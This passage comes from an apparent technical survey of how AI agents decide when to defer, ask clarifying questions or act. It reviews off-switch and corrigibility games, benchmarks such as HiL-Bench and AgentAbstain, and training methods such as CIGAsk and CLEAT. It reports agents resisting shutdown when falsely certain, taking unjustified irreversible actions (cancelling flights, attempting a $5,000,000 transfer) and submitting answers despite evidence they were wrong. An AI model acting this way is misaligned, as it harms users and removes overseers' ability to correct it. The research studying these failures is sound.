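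Exaggerating a system's uncertainty to make it defer can also make it less useful. *The Off-Switch Game* includes a simulation in which the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing which action to propose, and the loss grew with the number of actions available.

### Missing goals and false certainty

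A system can't ask about a goal it has never considered. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with a game in which θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action has a reward of 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe action has a reward of 1. One time in ten, a programming error flips a sign and the system calculates the risky reward as 2 + 52θ. The faulty system is still unsure about θ, but it expects a risky reward of either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice.

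The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games, and the human loses 50 in each, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since no game pays more than 2, the average is negative whatever advice the human gives. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to obey. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply here because it requires the system to have the right beliefs about the payoff, which a faulty reward function or a wrong prior prevents.

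Uncertainty leads an agent to ask only if the goals it is considering favour different actions. Suppose an agent told to delete old files is unsure whether "old" means older than thirty days or older than a year, and has not considered that the user might want to keep the tax records, which are three years old. It asks which cut-off to use, gets a correct answer and deletes the tax records, as it would have done under either answer.

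*Inverse Reward Design* has the same weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be expected to work unless the robot gives some weight to a reward close to the true one. If the robot described terrain only by colour values, its set of rewards would probably contain nothing suitable. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns of a similar problem in systems that modify themselves. A system might discard a concept such as consent because its reward never depended on it, and would then treat later corrections involving consent as noise. The paper predicts this from theory, not from observations of deployed systems.

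One response is to reserve some probability for goals that the system has not listed. In the backup example, where the agent should delete without asking only if it is more than 98% confident, a reserve of 3% would make it ask before every deletion with similar stakes, and it wouldn't know what to ask about. An open question, such as "Is there anything here you want to keep?", at least gives the user a chance to mention the tax records.

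Another approach does without a list of goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes an assistant that aims to increase the person's empowerment, roughly their influence over what happens next, because even a slightly wrong model of their reward can lead to serious harm. Carey instead proposes a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. In the game with the sign error, a system hard-coded to obey shutdown gives the human an average payoff of 0.9. The gain disappears if the system can avoid the point at which the human could stop it, so Carey also requires that the system have no incentive to remove or evade the module.

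An agent that is certain what an action is worth has no incentive to defer to a user who might err. If the agent is sure that a deletion is worth 10, and there is a 1% chance that the user will refuse by mistake, waiting is worth 9.9 and deleting at once is worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the payoff does best to wait only if the human never errs. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, likewise find that a system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

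An agent can be right not to defer to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car that should not let its passenger, a toddler on the way to preschool, switch it off. The danger is that an agent may be more certain than its evidence justifies. If a person has approved its last hundred deletions, it may become nearly sure about the next one, even though that deletion involves a kind of folder that none of the earlier approvals covered. Operators therefore have a reason to require a question or an approval before irreversible actions, however sure the agent is.

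### Assistance games in experiments

For years, researchers could solve only small assistance games, typically with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400 possible goals, in which an assistant that can't see the plan helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

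A standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing because most of its guesses early in training were wrong and lost points. Even the best version completed only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict the plan and the human's next actions, and a separate search procedure to choose what to do based on those predictions. Working with a simulated builder, it completed 27% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

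Laidlaw and colleagues then tested an assistant of this kind with real people in Minecraft. Participants needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant never asked a question in words but learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one block, it removed the rest of the extra row. This works in Minecraft because anyone can put a block back, but deleted backups can't be restored that way.

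Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add written questions to the game. In their method, REVOIR, a language model writes several descriptions of what the user might want and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then compares the expected benefit of a question with the burden of asking it, much as Dong and colleagues' method does. The model can write new descriptions as the conversation goes on, so the set of possible goals isn't fixed in advance, though the user's true goal may still be missing.

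In a test of household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions. Its advantage over constant asking therefore came partly from knowing what users tend to want. The users were simulated, and REVOIR asked all its questions before starting work.

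The other test used ambiguous factual queries. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on their corrections, while the other methods did not cut back. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, left to reason for itself, asked very few clarifying questions when its reasoning effort was raised above the low setting, apparently because it spent the extra effort on composing its answer.

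Relying on corrections makes sense when a wrong answer only wastes the user's time. REVOIR's cost function can include the harm of a wrong action, but in the test with corrections it depended only on message length. An agent that used that version to decide what to do with the backups might delete them first and wait for the user to object.

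## Noticing that an instruction is incomplete

An agent can't ask about a goal it has never considered, so it first has to notice that the user might mean something else. Its confidence is weak evidence that an instruction was clear, because that confidence doesn't account for readings the agent never generated. For example, if the only reading of "old" it generates is "older than thirty days", it may be 99% sure of that reading even when the user had another in mind.

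Noticing that an instruction is incomplete is a different ability from carrying it out. An agent can write a working deletion script and still not notice that nobody told it which cut-off date to use.

### Comparing several readings

One way to look for gaps is to have a language model interpret the same request several times and see whether the results differ. ClarifyGPT, a system for programming tasks, has the model write several programs for one request, runs them on the same inputs and groups those that behave alike. If there is more than one group, the model asks a question about how they differ. Otherwise, the system treats the request as clear.

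Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether incomplete requests produce different programs. One of their examples asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number of any kind, but the intended answer was the largest whole number. All the programs were wrong in the same way, so comparing them did not reveal the error.

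Richter and Papadakis gave three models ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of 378 short Python tasks and collected ten programs for each. Depending on the model and the version, all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the tasks. On 23% to 55% of the tasks, they behaved identically and were all wrong, compared with roughly one task in ten with the original descriptions.

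The researchers also simulated the whole dialogue with GPT-4.1-mini, using a second model as a user who knew what the program should do. On the ambiguous tasks, asking questions raised the share solved from 36% to 51%, still well short of the 76% solved with the original descriptions. On 23% of these tasks, the model returned a wrong program without asking anything. It could ask only about differences among its own programs, so if they all got the main point wrong and differed in how they handled a rare input, it asked about the rare input.

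Taking more samples helps, but it gets expensive. By the 3/n rule, one needs about 300 programs that all agree to be 95% confident that the model would produce a different reading less than 1% of the time. Generating 300 programs for each of the 378 tasks would cost about $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $1.30 for one program each. Even then, the result only predicts what the model would write next time, which may differ from what the user wants.

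Some of the shared errors probably occurred because the problems were hard, even when the model understood them. On a set of difficult competition problems, the programs agreed on a wrong answer for 18% to 32% of the original tasks, and removing details from the descriptions hardly changed that rate.

An agent could use the same method on the backups by planning the deletion ten times and comparing the lists of files. If the lists match, the doubt about what "old" means may make no difference on this server, or the agent may have overlooked the tax records in all ten plans.

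### Asking the model how sure it is

Another method, which takes fewer resources, is to ask the model for its confidence or calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such measures on 539 factual questions, each written in three versions: one with a single right answer, one that accepted any of several answers (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one that left out a detail anyone would need to answer it.

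Measured uncertainty was lower on questions with a missing detail than on questions the models got wrong. The models picked an interpretation and answered confidently, and they almost never asked what the user meant. Questions with several acceptable answers raised measured uncertainty, even though any of those answers would do, because a model that spreads its probability evenly over N good answers gives each one only 1/N. An agent that asked whenever its uncertainty was high would bother users about harmless choices and miss many of the incomplete requests.

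Goloburda and colleagues scored each measure by how well it ranked good responses above bad ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The models' stated confidence averaged 0.61 on the clear questions and 0.42 when the researchers mixed in questions with a missing detail. The best measure on the mixed set scored only 0.45. The study tested GPT-4.1 and four open-weight models. None were trained to reason at length before answering, so newer models may do better.

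Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* provides some evidence on recent frontier models. Their reported confidence now matches their average accuracy noticeably better, but they have not clearly improved at telling the tasks they will solve from those they won't. The second ability matters more for an agent about to delete files. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every command and is right nine times in ten is well calibrated, but its reports can't be used to identify which commands are wrong.

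### Separating two kinds of doubt

A single confidence figure also doesn't show why an agent is unsure. A shopping agent may be unsure because hundreds of shirts look alike, or because the user never gave a size. It should search more carefully in the first case and ask in the second.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent report two numbers at every step. Before choosing an action, the agent rates how much the request leaves open, from 0 (there is one correct interpretation) through 0.5 (the user probably has an unstated preference) to 1 (critical details are missing). At 0.5 or above, it must ask for clarification. It then separately rates its confidence that the chosen action will help.

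Matsnev tested this with five models in a simulated shop and a simulated household, after removing details from half of the tasks. A household instruction might become "put a mug somewhere". The main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. Precision is the share of the agent's requests for clarification that came on incomplete tasks, and recall is the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked for clarification. The average F1 was 0.68 in the household and 0.46 in the shop, compared with 0.39 and 0.18 for agents that reported a single confidence figure.

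These gains are less impressive than they look because half the tasks were incomplete, so an agent that asked every time would score about 0.67 without detecting anything. With two numbers, the agents decided correctly whether to ask 68% of the time in the household and 49% in the shop, where asking every time would be right 50% of the time. The models also differed widely, with GLM-4.7 asking for clarification on 83% of the incomplete shopping requests and GPT-5.1 on 11%.

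The ratings were also crude. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, GPT-5.1's recall in the household fell from 48% to 4%, presumably because the model seldom gave a rating above the middle of the scale. The extra reporting also lowered the average share of tasks completed across all the test sets from 28.6% to 27.0%. In the failures that Matsnev inspected, agents had often spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task.

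### Tracing each action to a source

Another approach ignores the agent's confidence and looks for evidence behind each action. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built ProvenanceGuard, a separate program that examines any action that would change something before the agent carries it out. It uses a language model to make three checks in turn:

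1. Is the tool suitable for this step? If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends money is not.
2. Does each value come from the user's words or an earlier result? An amount of $300 has no source if the user said $30.
3. Is this the only action the context supports? If the user says "handle it" about a payment request, paying and declining both fit.

The guard stops the action if any check fails, and the agent can then ask the user. The model making the third check is not given the proposed action, because the action might bias its output toward approval.

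The second check is particularly useful against confident misreading because it works even if no one thinks of another interpretation. If the agent proposes to delete everything older than thirty days, but that figure doesn't appear in the conversation or the agent's earlier results, the value has no source. The guard can catch this even if neither model generated a one-year cut-off as an alternative. It is much less likely to catch a missing exception. If the user asks the agent to delete nightly copies older than a year, every value in the command has a source, and the command doesn't mention the tax records that should be exempt.

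She and colleagues tested the guard with 11 language models. They first used 148 recorded runs, most with incomplete requests, in which GPT-5 had taken an action the user's words did not justify. A plain prompt asking whether the action was aligned with the user's request missed 44.3% of these, a single prompt listing all three checks missed 14.7%, and the full guard missed 2.1%. On a second set of 62 runs with a broader mix of errors, the guard cut misses from 32.4% to 18.7%, but it gave no improvement with GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the checking model.

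The guard also stopped 14.5% of runs in which the agent had done nothing wrong, compared with 10.9% for the plain prompt. The difference was not statistically significant, but 34 such runs are too few to rule out a real increase. False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where most actions are presumably fine. If one run in twenty contained an error, these rates would mean about 49 justified stops and 138 needless ones per thousand runs. That might be acceptable before irreversible deletions but not before every file edit.

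The guard also relies on the agent's plan to determine what each step is for. If the agent misunderstood the user when making the plan, the guard may allow a mistaken action because it fits the plan.

### Missing facts in longer tasks

These methods mostly look for gaps in the request itself, but an agent may discover a gap only after it has started work. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 tasks, half of which involve changing real software and half writing database queries. In each task, annotators removed or obscured three to five critical facts. Of these gaps, 42% were missing information, such as a query about "quick pit stops" with no time limit. Another 36% were ambiguous requests, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", and 22% were contradictions.

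The annotators rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing. For instance, a missing port number did not count if it was 8080, because experienced developers would guess it. Trinh and colleagues also required that reference models pass a task no more than 5% of the time without help, and that at least one of them pass it close to 90% of the time when given all the facts.

Agents could ask questions of a stand-in for a human colleague, the language model Llama-3.3-70B, which had a list of the removed facts. If a question was about one of those facts, the stand-in supplied the fact. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". The table shows the percentage of tasks each model passed at least once in three attempts and the percentage of gaps it asked about. Trinh and colleagues added the last two models later and give no full-information scores for them.

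| Model | Database, all facts given | Database, had to ask | Software, all facts given | Software, had to ask | Gaps asked about (database / software) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86 | 5 | 67 | 2 | 14 / 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 17 | 67 | 1 | 23 / 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 35 | 85 | 5 | 59 / 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 39 | 69 | 9 | 61 / 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 39 | – | 15 | 63 / 35 |
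| GPT-5.5 | – | 27 | – | 32 | 52 / 55 |

The drop is so steep partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass, so it can notice most of what is missing and still usually fail. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions covering 61% of the gaps. If it found each of four gaps independently at that rate, it would find all four in about 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time. Its actual pass rate was 39%.

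Many gaps became apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in database requests when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it could read just the request. The agent with the backups might likewise discover the retired machine's folder only when it lists the files on the server, so checking the instruction once at the start would not be enough.

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models in the original test asked fewer than two questions per task and mostly went ahead on false assumptions. In one case, GPT-5.4 wrote a query using a database column that did not exist, according to its instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only 36% were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a problem and carried on regardless. In 8 of the 20 database failures where it pursued the wrong goal or made something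 up, it submitted an answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong, even though it could have asked a question.

The low scores reflect both whether an agent noticed a problem and whether it asked a specific enough question. The stand-in rejected very broad questions, so an agent that noticed a problem and asked "Is there anything here you want to keep?" would have learned nothing, though a human colleague might have answered.

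Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, separately on 120 tasks of each type, rewarding questions that targeted a missing fact and penalising those that did not. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, reports that the model's F1 score for asking rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions about software, which suggests that it learned a more general skill than spotting common gaps in database requests.

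### Telling complete instructions from incomplete ones

Every task in HiL-Bench has something missing, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would also interrupt a user whose instructions were complete. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested for both kinds of error with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair, while in the other a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or a conflicting record, means it should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

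Liu and colleagues tested 17 models: six from OpenAI (ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5), three from Anthropic, two from Google and six open-weight models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, getting 59.5% and 59.4% of the pairs right, and GPT-4o did worst, with 33.0%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of the tasks where they should not. The best score was 69% on pairs with a missing detail and 53% on pairs with an ambiguous action.

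A model that completed one version of a pair was no more likely to stop correctly on the other, and if anything was slightly less likely to (average correlation −0.10). Newer models were not reliably better at stopping either. Later Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by stopping when they should, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at stopping.

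When the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5,000,000 in a task that called for restraint, and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

Language models wrote the tasks and GPT-5.4 judged the replies, although human annotators rated 94% to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed. A refusal earns the same credit as a question, so the scores don't measure how often the agents asked for the missing information.

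Earlier work suggests that when an instruction is incomplete, agents often guess instead of asking. In their survey of related research, Liu and colleagues cite Noisy-ToolBench, where agents invented values that their tools needed but the requests lacked. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) likewise found that when coding agents acted on the wrong target, the main cause was an instruction that left the target unclear.

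Results on later models are mixed. Across both kinds of HiL-Bench task, GPT-5.4 passed 9% and GPT-5.5 passed 29%. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026), a follow-up, still put the ceiling at around 30% for agents that had to ask clarifying questions.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested four frontier models on 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts. When facts were missing, 58% to 98% of the models' first plans were unworkable, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts. The tasks also included similarly worded facts that made no difference to the best plan. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that did not, so when they looked for missing information, they were only slightly better than chance at finding what they needed.

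## Choosing a question and training a model to ask it

An agent that has noticed a gap still has to choose a question. The agent with the backups could ask about the cut-off date, the tax records, or what to call the log of deleted files. It could rank these questions by how much it would learn from the answers or by how much the answers would improve its actions, and the two rankings can differ sharply.

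### Information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain an agent is. If the agent gives each possible goal i a probability pᵢ, its entropy in bits is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain of one goal and highest when all the goals are equally likely. The information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it.

Suppose a user wants a report that could be in any of eight formats, all equally likely. The entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and asking which format the user wants removes all of it. Without asking, the agent would pick the wrong format seven times in eight. If a wrong format counts as a loss of 1, asking reduces the expected loss by 0.875.

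Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the user wants a database deleted. The entropy is only 0.47 bits, so a yes-or-no question yields less than a sixth as much information as the question about formats. Suppose also that a wanted deletion has a value of 10 and an unwanted one a value of −5,000. As with the irreplaceable backups, the answer is then worth 9 on average, before subtracting the trouble of asking, which is about ten times as much as the question about formats saves.

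The rankings differ because information gain depends only on probabilities. A yes-or-no question about page numbers would also yield 0.47 bits if the agent were 90% sure of the answer.

Even within one task, equal amounts of information can have unequal value. Suppose the agent narrows down the eight formats with three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the number remaining. Each answer provides 1 bit, but the chance of a wrong guess falls from 7/8 to 3/4, then to 1/2, then to 0, so the questions reduce it by 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. If each question carried a penalty of 0.2, an agent that valued them one at a time would never ask the first, even though all three together would reduce the chance of a wrong guess by 0.875 for a total penalty of 0.6.

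*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an informative question that doesn't help an agent decide. The agent must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers may reveal a lot about them but can't affect the choice, whereas asking when they need to arrive can settle it.

### Ranking questions by their expected value

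Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, ranked questions by value, using posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. In their example, someone wants help with a setting on a computer running the Ubuntu operating system but doesn't give the version. A reader could ask which version it is, what make the wifi card is, or whether the computer runs Ubuntu 14.10 with one particular kernel and processor type. The make of the wifi card is unlikely to matter. The last question is so specific that the answer will probably be "no" or "I don't know", neither of which helps much.

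For each post, their system gathered ten candidate questions that readers had asked about that post and similar ones. One neural network estimated how likely each answer was, and another estimated how useful the post would be with that answer added. The value of question q about post p is the average usefulness over the possible answers a:

value(q) = Σ P(a | p, q) · U(p + a)

Rao and Daumé built a dataset of about 77,000 posts and had pairs of experts judge the candidate questions for 500 of them. For 27.7% of posts, the system's first choice was a question that at least one expert had called the best. The figure was 25.2% for a similar network without the expected-value calculation and 17.5% for random choice. When the researchers removed the question that a reader had asked, the differences between the networks were no longer statistically significant.

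The system could rank questions but not determine whether any was worth asking. It also measured usefulness by how complete a post would become, without accounting for the harm a mistake would cause.

### Why ordinary training favours an immediate answer

Language models can write their own questions, but the usual way of training them discourages it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the cause is how developers collect preferences. Annotators see a conversation and rank several possible next replies. They may find a complete answer based on a guess more helpful than a question, because they never see what the question would have led to.

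Their remedy is to judge each reply by how the conversation ends. Suppose several simulated users ask the same question about football but mean different sports. A direct answer suits only those who meant the sport it describes. If the model instead asks which sport they mean, each user replies, the model answers, and the user checks whether the answer is the one they expected. The reply that satisfies more users is preferred. If there is a tie, the direct answer is preferred, so the model gains nothing by asking when a direct answer would have satisfied everyone.

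Zhang and colleagues trained three small models this way. Compared with training on single replies, this method improved how well the models' answers matched the ones users expected by 4% to 5%, and the models' judgement of when to ask by 3%.

These preferences depend on how many users get the right answer, not on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A direct answer that is right for nine users in ten ranks below a question that gets all ten the right answer, whether the tenth user would have read about the wrong sport or lost a database.

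### CIGAsk's two rewards

More recent methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and training makes the ones that earn the most reward more likely. If only the final answer is rewarded, a model that rarely asks questions has few chances to learn that asking helps. The CIGAsk method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) therefore adds one reward for asking useful questions and another for asking at the right time.

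The main test uses questions about financial tables. For example, a user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. During training, GPT-4o simulates a user who knows which year they meant.

The first reward grades a question by the reply it brings. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct final answer with the user's reply in the conversation, and again with the reply removed:

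gain = log P(correct answer | with reply) − log P(correct answer | without reply)

If the reply "2019" raised this probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain would be the natural log of 4, or about 1.39. A vague question such as "Could you provide more context?" may only lead the user to repeat the request, which would make the gain close to zero. CIGAsk caps the gain at 2 and multiplies it by 0.3.

The copy stays frozen so that the grading standard doesn't change as the model learns. When Li and colleagues had the current model grade its own questions instead, the score for final answers dropped from 0.795 to 0.607, where 1 is a perfect match.

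The second reward depends on whether human annotators labelled the query ambiguous. The model earns 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear query, and earns nothing for answering one directly.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,952 queries. Training also rewarded every version for the accuracy of its final answer.

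| Additional rewards | Answer score | Asked when the query was ambiguous | Asked when the query was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Ambiguity bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The ambiguity bonus accounts for most of the increase in asking. The information reward mainly improves the questions. On queries where the model asked a question, adding this reward to the bonus raised the answer score from 0.700 to 0.768. Prompting worked much less well. When a prompt let the untrained model choose between asking and answering, it asked less often on ambiguous queries (33%) than on clear ones (41%). Each figure for a trained model comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

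CIGAsk also depends on a simulated user that answers correctly. In one test, a model with 3 billion parameters played the user, and Li and colleagues found that only one of the eight replies they checked matched the user's intended meaning. The model trained with this user asked clarifying questions for only 46% of ambiguous queries, presumably because good questions often went unrewarded.

### Rewarding belief in the user's goal

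In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a similar reward to agents that use tools. They add a small second model, the clarifier, to an agent that handles simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. After each tool call, the clarifier either asks the customer one question or stays silent.

The model's reward for a question is the change in the average log-probability, per word or part of a word, that it assigns to a full statement of the customer's goal. In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones and pay with a particular gift card. If the model asks whether they still want the exchange, the customer only repeats themselves, and the average falls from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. If it asks how they want to pay, the customer mentions the gift card, and the average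 rises to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. Asking nothing earns 0, so a question that only adds repetition scores lower than no question.

Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on conversations from the shop and tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. It raised the average success rate across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task. A larger, untrained clarifier asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate slightly, to 23.0%. The results for individual agents are rough because, with only 50 airline tasks, a single task changes an agent's airline success rate by two percentage points.

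They also tried rewarding questions that a language model judged to be good. With one of the agents, this version did as well as the original on the shop tasks but lowered success on the airline tasks from 14.3% to 8.0%, so a question that the judge rates as good apparently doesn't always help the agent.

For the same agent, the average success rate was 15.4% with no questions, 17.8% with the trained clarifier and 18% when the customer stated everything at the start. The clarifier therefore provided nearly all the benefit of having the full information from the start, but the agent still failed more than four in five tasks because it could not carry them out.

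### Comparing asking with carrying on

A question wastes the user's time if the agent ignores the answer, and it adds nothing if the agent would have succeeded anyway. CLEAT, a training method from Huang and colleagues, therefore estimates a question's value as the agent's average score when it asks the question minus its average score when it simply carries on, which may include asking questions of its own.

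To measure this, they stop a simulated conversation and continue it several times with the same hidden goal. In the standard setup, the agent carries on without asking in two runs, asks the most promising question in two more, and asks a different question in the fifth. If the two runs without a question scored 0 and 1, and the two with the most promising question both scored 1, that question would be worth 0.5, the difference between the two averages.

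The results are used to train a small predictor to estimate a question's value from the conversation and, at the same time, to train the agent to choose questions and use the answers. The measurements have to continue throughout training because the value of asking rises as the agent gets better at using answers and falls as it gets better at working without them. After training, the system asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero, and otherwise the agent carries on without asking.

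Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT on ten sets of tasks using Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. CLEAT had the highest average score on all ten. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method. It was right 84.0% of the time about whether an instruction was complete enough to act on, compared with 77.5% for the next best method. Its leads on airline, retail and telecom customer service were only 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points, about as large as the variation between training runs.

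Huang and colleagues also compared information gain with value directly. During training, the predictor helps decide which questions to try out, and in one experiment they replaced its estimates with estimates of information gain. Success on the airline tasks fell from 35.0% to 23.3%, below the 26.7% that the agent achieved with no guidance. The telecom results followed the same pattern. Huang and colleagues suggest that informative questions may have used up turns that the agent needed for the task. On four other sets of tasks, information gain was better than no guidance but worse than value.

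This training requires replaying the same conversation with the same hidden goal, which is easy with a simulated user but hard with a person. Another model also lists at most six missing facts for the system to choose from, so the system can't ask about the tax records if they aren't on the list.

The value CLEAT learns is also measured in benchmark points. If a completed task scores 1 and a failed one 0, an agent that would succeed nine times in ten without asking can gain at most 0.1 on average from a question. The limit is the same whether failure means a report in the wrong format or a lost database, unless the designers score these failures differently.

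### Which facts matter, and which questions users can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, looked for the facts that make the most difference in software work. They took 500 real bug reports and change requests, removed one to three kinds of information from each, and gave a coding agent a sample of 700 shortened versions. The agent solved 43.8% of the tasks with the full versions and 23.7% with the shortened ones.

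They then used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among contributors by averaging over the combinations in which they can appear. Information about the error, such as an error message, had the largest share, at 34%. Details of how to make the fix had 18%, software versions 16%, steps to reproduce the problem 14%, the expected behaviour 11%, and outside references 7%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is approximate. An error message probably helps so much because it can point to the file that needs fixing.

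Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the facts people omit most often are not the ones that matter most. Their evidence is mixed, because their table and text disagree about whether error information or expected behaviour is missing most often. Software versions are a clearer case, since they ranked third in importance but were missing from only 3% of the incomplete reports the researchers examined.

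A question about an important fact is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. A typical answerable question was "Which Python version?", and a typical unanswerable one was "What is the optimal version?" A user can share an error log but probably can't say in what order the program's internal components run. Answerable questions generally asked for as little as possible, and for something the user could see, copy or try. These differences were statistically significant but small. A real user may also know more or less than the report contains.

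They used both findings to train CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks all its questions before the coding agent starts work. The table shows the results on 250 shortened reports. The last row shows the agent's success on the full versions.

| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
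| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| None, with full reports | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI solved only three more tasks than GPT-5, but it asked 41% fewer questions. On these figures, CLARITI got roughly one useful answer per task and GPT-5 nearly two, so CLARITI's choice of what to ask about must have compensated for getting fewer answers. CLARITI directed 26% of its questions at error information, compared with 10% for GPT-5. Given a report of stray spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots, while GPT-5 asked, among other things, about the typesetting code behind the spaces.

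### Why more questions stop helping

Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that success levelled off as the number of questions grew, while the share of answerable questions fell. Deng and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied the maximum number of questions. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21%. Once the limit passed 16, average success stopped improving, and success on the airline tasks clearly declined.

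One reason is that a task has a limited number of missing facts that matter and that the user can supply. After those, an agent can only ask about trivia or things the user doesn't know. Extra questions can also do harm, because they fill the conversation with irrelevant replies that the agent has to work with, and the agent may run out of turns.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues believe that unanswerable questions are especially damaging. When they removed the reward for answerability, CLARITI's success rate fell from 36.8% to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Unanswerable questions can't fully explain this drop, since 34% of this version's questions were answerable, the same share as for GPT-5 nano, which had a success rate of 29.6%.

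These limits describe averages over tasks in which every failure counts the same. In the backups example, if questions are ordered by how often such details matter, the one about the tax records might come fourth, and an agent allowed three questions would never ask it. Before an irreversible action, the order should also reflect what a wrong assumption would destroy.

### How a reward for asking produces needless questions

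Rewarding a model for asking questions can also make it ask unnecessary ones. CIGAsk's model asked clarifying questions on about 3.6% of clear queries without the ambiguity bonus and about 26.0% with it. Only 16% of the dataset's queries are ambiguous, so with the bonus the model would ask about 140 necessary questions and 218 unnecessary ones per thousand queries.

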